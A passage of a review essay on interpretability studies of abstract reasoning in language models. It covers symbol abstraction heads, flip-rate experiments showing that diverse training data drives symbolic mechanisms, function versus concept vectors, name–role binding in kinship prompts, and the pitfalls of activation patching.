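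But the paper makes the broader claim that reasoning in large language models depends on symbolic mechanisms, and two rules about repetition aren't enough evidence for that. In these puzzles, role A always coincides with the first position in an example and role B with the second. The model needs to store only one bit, "repeat the first word" or "repeat the second", and it could do that by recording a position instead of using a variable. Puzzles in which each role can appear in different positions would be a better test. Sameness is also about the easiest relation to detect between two tokens. The shuffled alphabets required a solver to see that one letter follows another in an unfamiliar order, and this experiment doesn't show that the same heads could do that.

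The researchers identified the attention heads using 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they didn't examine the 5% it got wrong. They call the mechanism emergent because nobody designed it, which is different from the 2022 meaning of the term.

### How a high score can hide a shortcut

Examining Llama3-70B's heads doesn't show why they formed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch so that they could vary the training data. Most used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with about 90 million parameters. Each prompt contained one example and a query, like "cat dog cat pen cup", but with arbitrary tokens instead of words.

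The networks developed symbol abstraction heads in their first layer, but not the other two types. They held the two query tokens in separate parts of the hidden state and, depending on the rule, rotated them so that the right one ended up where the output layer reads. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other identified a token's role perfectly in the first five layers and the right answer perfectly from the eighth layer on. These networks therefore infer a rule the way Llama3-70B does, but apply it differently.

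Li and Webb's main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the hidden states at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In a new ABA prompt, they then swapped one average for the other at that position, in every layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network now gives the answer that the opposite rule would give, such as "cup" instead of "pen". If it is high, one vector stands for the rule whatever the tokens are, and the answer depends on that vector. Four changes to the training data affected it:

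| What varied | Flip rate with less diverse data | Flip rate with more diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens), 5% (100) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (none) |

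The first row isn't very informative, because networks trained on 200 prompts failed on new prompts, so there was no general method to find in them. The last row is striking because accuracy on ordinary new prompts stayed near the maximum throughout.

When every token has a fixed role, half of the tokens appear only as A and half only as B. If "cat" is always an A and appears third, the rule must be ABA. The network can therefore learn that "cat" in that place means "repeat the first token of the query", without detecting that "cat" appeared twice. An ordinary test can't expose this shortcut because its tokens keep their usual roles.

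Li and Webb exposed it by reversing the roles at test time, so that "cat" appeared as a B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if every token had a fixed role in training, but did well if none did. Networks with a large vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training, probably because learning one rule is much easier than learning a separate fact about each of 10,000 tokens. The two measures are not fully independent, because Li and Webb also measured the flip rate for these networks on reversed prompts.

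This is the same logic as the shuffled alphabets, except that Li and Webb introduced the shortcut themselves, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which letter sequences GPT-4 was trained on.

#### A change of method that the score doesn't show

Even the networks with small vocabularies sometimes changed their method with more training. Li and Webb measured the flip rate for each vocabulary size when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, it was 5% or less at that point, but it rose sharply when they trained the networks far longer. With 50 tokens, the flip rate rose about 6.5 times as late in training as accuracy did.

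The delay resembles grokking, but these networks had high accuracy on new prompts long before the switch. An ordinary benchmark curve would therefore have stayed high and flat while the networks replaced a narrow method with a more general one.

A much smaller network, with half a million parameters, skipped the early phase on the 50-token task. Its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off, though it took longer to master the task. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If so, extra capacity can delay abstraction, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual scaling curves.

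Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, also found that size alone didn't help. Their small transformers learned facts about two groups of entities with matching relations, and had to name an entity's counterpart in the other group. The models learned to do this only after they had learned the facts and how to combine them. They never learned it when the data contained only 100 kinds of relation. Networks of medium width succeeded more often than narrower or wider ones.

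#### Networks without attention

Attention compares tokens, which seems useful for detecting repetition. Li and Webb altered the transformer in three ways that should have made symbolic processing harder, such as using the same projection for queries, keys and values. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two of the variants and averaged about 90% in the third. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

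They conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The effect of data is well supported and appeared again in a second task, where the network had to read "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and answer "tall". In that task, fixed roles lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%.

The conclusion about architecture is less secure. Every prompt had five tokens in fixed places, so a network without attention didn't have to search for the relevant ones, as it would have to in ordinary text. It also has no separate hidden state for each token, so the researchers added the vector to its whole internal state. A flip rate of 100% therefore means that one direction controls which token the network repeats. Li and Webb say it is an open question how the network does this.

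### Vectors that drive answers and vectors that keep the relation

Yang and colleagues varied only the words, while Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also varied the layout. They used seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and past tenses, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

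The researchers picked attention heads by two methods. The first, activation patching, started with a corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", which contains no consistent relation. They inserted each head's average output from proper antonym prompts and measured how much more probable "dirty" became. The summed output of the strongest heads is a function vector, an idea from earlier work. Adding the antonym function vector to a prompt that contains only "fast:" can make a model write "slow".

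The second method, representational similarity analysis, compared each head's outputs on all 1,050 prompts to check whether prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs regardless of format. The summed output of the heads that scored best on this test is a concept vector.

The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. In every model, the two top-five lists shared no heads, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. The top-100 lists overlapped more, sharing 6 to 39 heads.

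Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice, so they had very little in common. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by question format.

To see what each vector does, the researchers mixed examples of antonyms and of translation into French in one prompt and ended it with "salty". Without interference, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the start of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format:

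| Format the vector came from | Largest gain from the function vector | Largest gain from the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open question, French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

In this example, which covers a single word and adds each vector at its best layer, the function vectors carried over the format of the prompts they came from, while the concept vectors pointed to the same English word each time. Across all the tests, concept vectors were more consistent, but function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched.

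Concept vectors also depend on the prompt. They can strengthen a relation that it already contains, but they can hardly start a task by themselves. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues added each vector to prompts without any examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors reached 58% and concept vectors 2%, even though the researchers multiplied the concept vectors by ten.

#### No stable vector for "next"

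The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". One set of prompts used familiar lists, as in Monday → Tuesday or a → b. Others showed a row of symbols such as ". a c . * b . d" and asked for the letter just before or after the star. If the model used one abstract representation of "next", some attention heads should have responded to it in all these tasks.

None did, and the best head's similarity score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. Instead, the vectors grouped by task. Yet Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the familiar lists right and 62% of the star problems, where guessing among four letters would give 25%. It evidently could find the next item without relying on a shared vector of this kind.

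Opiełka and colleagues connect this with the letter-string puzzles. On the puzzles about "next", the model's accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to 10% when two letters had moved and to zero when ten or more had. The link is plausible, but 35% is already a low score, equal to seven correct answers on about 20 prompts. The tasks also differ from one another more than English and French antonym questions do. Recalling that Tuesday follows Monday and finding a letter to the right of a star may share little beyond the word "next". The researchers assume that people use a single abstraction for both, but they didn't test people. They also acknowledge that their method detects only linear representations, so it could miss a nonlinear representation of "next".

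### Limited abstraction or a division of labour

A model may use an abstract representation of a concept even if the heads that drive its answer are tied to a format, because it must also represent the format somewhere. A person who knows that "sweet" is the opposite of "salty" must still know whether to say it in French or write the letter of an option. Similarly, a model could form an abstract representation first and a format-specific one closer to the answer.

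Opiełka and colleagues (2026) propose two explanations. Concept heads may detect the relation while function heads carry it out. Or the concept heads may be a backup circuit that plays no part in ordinary answers, in which case the abstract relation would be encoded but unused, like much of what probes find.

Their evidence is mixed. Activation patching never picked out the concept heads, even when the researchers copied values from one format into another, which is consistent with the backup circuit. The two kinds of head also sit in similar layers, whereas a simple relay would put the detectors earlier. But concept vectors change answers when the relation is already in the prompt, so the later layers can use them. A better test would be to switch off the concept heads and check whether the function heads still work, especially in an unfamiliar format. If performance didn't change, the case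 for a division of labour would be weak.

It is still unclear whether models represent relations such as antonyms abstractly. Llama 3.1 70B's handling of "next" is better described as limited abstraction, because the researchers found no shared vector and the model's performance broke down on unfamiliar alphabets.

Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads as the ones that produce function vectors in their task, with a correlation of 0.82. The heads they call symbolic are therefore of the kind that turned out to depend on format. A head can ignore which words fill a pattern and still depend on how the prompt is laid out, but only an experiment that changes the layout would detect that.

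### Names, roles and family trees

Qin and colleagues studied relations other than repetition, such as kinship and order of age. They tested 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of problem. Each prompt stated two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relationship that it didn't state. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could solve most kinds of problem, and performance was as good with random three-letter names as with real ones.

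The researchers combined hidden states from different prompts, a method they call a mosaic experiment. One prompt described Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and a second described Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If a model stores a fact as a label on a person, the inserted states would contain "has mother Daisy", and the model would name Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, the models treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, so the hidden states held the name separately from the role.

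A further experiment tested whether the two parts simply add up:

hidden state ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

If so, subtracting the states for Daisy as a grandmother from those for Daisy as a granddaughter should cancel the name and leave the difference between the roles. The researchers added this difference to Alice's states and subtracted it from Carol's. In most settings, the models then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles.

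They also tested whether a model works out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while reading, or stores the two links and combines them when the question comes. They replaced the states for the second fact with states from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, making Carol Alice's sister. If the models had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, their answers would then have fitted "sister". Most still fitted "granddaughter", so the models mainly combined the links at the end. In some conditions, chiefly with family trees, the answers shifted towards those that fitted the other prompt, and the researchers don't know why.

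Finally, they edited the stored information that leads from a role back to a name. After one edit, a model still said that Beth was Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. The account predicted this inconsistency, because the two questions use different stored links.

These experiments are better evidence of abstract structure than the ABA puzzles. They cover more relations and models, and the roles in a family tree are more than positions in a list. But each problem had only three people and two facts in a fixed sentence pattern, and the researchers changed the names while keeping the ordinary relation words. When Pashby's kinship problems replaced "parent" with "nuk", models that answered immediately did worse. Both findings could hold for the same model, which may reliably bind any name to a role but still have trouble mapping an unfamiliar relation word to the right relation.

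### What interventions can miss

An intervention shows how an altered network behaves, which may differ from how the normal one works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several ways this can mislead. Copied values can produce the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway, although researchers disagree about how common this is. Copied values can also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. If researchers remove a component the model normally uses, other parts may compensate and make it seem unnecessary.

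A component's effect can also depend on other components. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% if neither of two heads works, 10% if only one does and 90% if both do. Repairing one head when both have failed doesn't change the probability, so each head looks useless, but removing one when both work lowers it by 80 percentage points, so each looks responsible for nearly all of the model's success. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching scores always mix a component's own effect with such interactions. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, this hid some components and exaggerated the effects of others. Patching might have missed the concept heads for this reason, since the researchers ranked heads one at a time.

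For these reasons, no single intervention is strong evidence for a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a combination that would be: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Yang and colleagues showed the first two, with new prompts of the same form. Qin and colleagues came close to the third, because the model still answered correctly after they averaged out the information about names almost everywhere in its stored keys and values.

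These findings are also limited because experiments on immediate answers can't detect methods that a model uses only when it reasons in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images as well as text. The models saw two pictures with a shared pattern, such as small–large–small, and chose between a new picture with that pattern and one that reused the old objects in a different pattern. Switching off the three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that most favoured the shared pattern reduced its immediate answers to chance. Switching off the same kind of head also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1 more than switching off random heads, so these heads matter beyond this one task. But when the model with its three heads switched off could reason step by step in writing, it chose the shared pattern 100% of the time, so it had another way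 to identify the pattern.

Nearly all the evidence about abstract representations comes from immediate answers. Qin and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, and the other studies of language models took the next token as the answer. Outside researchers also need access to a model's internal values, so they can study only open models, and most of those described here date from 2024 or 2025. The networks that Li and Webb trained are even smaller and learned only one kind of task. Only the developers of the strongest current models can now test directly whether those models represent relations more abstractly or mostly reach them by writing out the steps.
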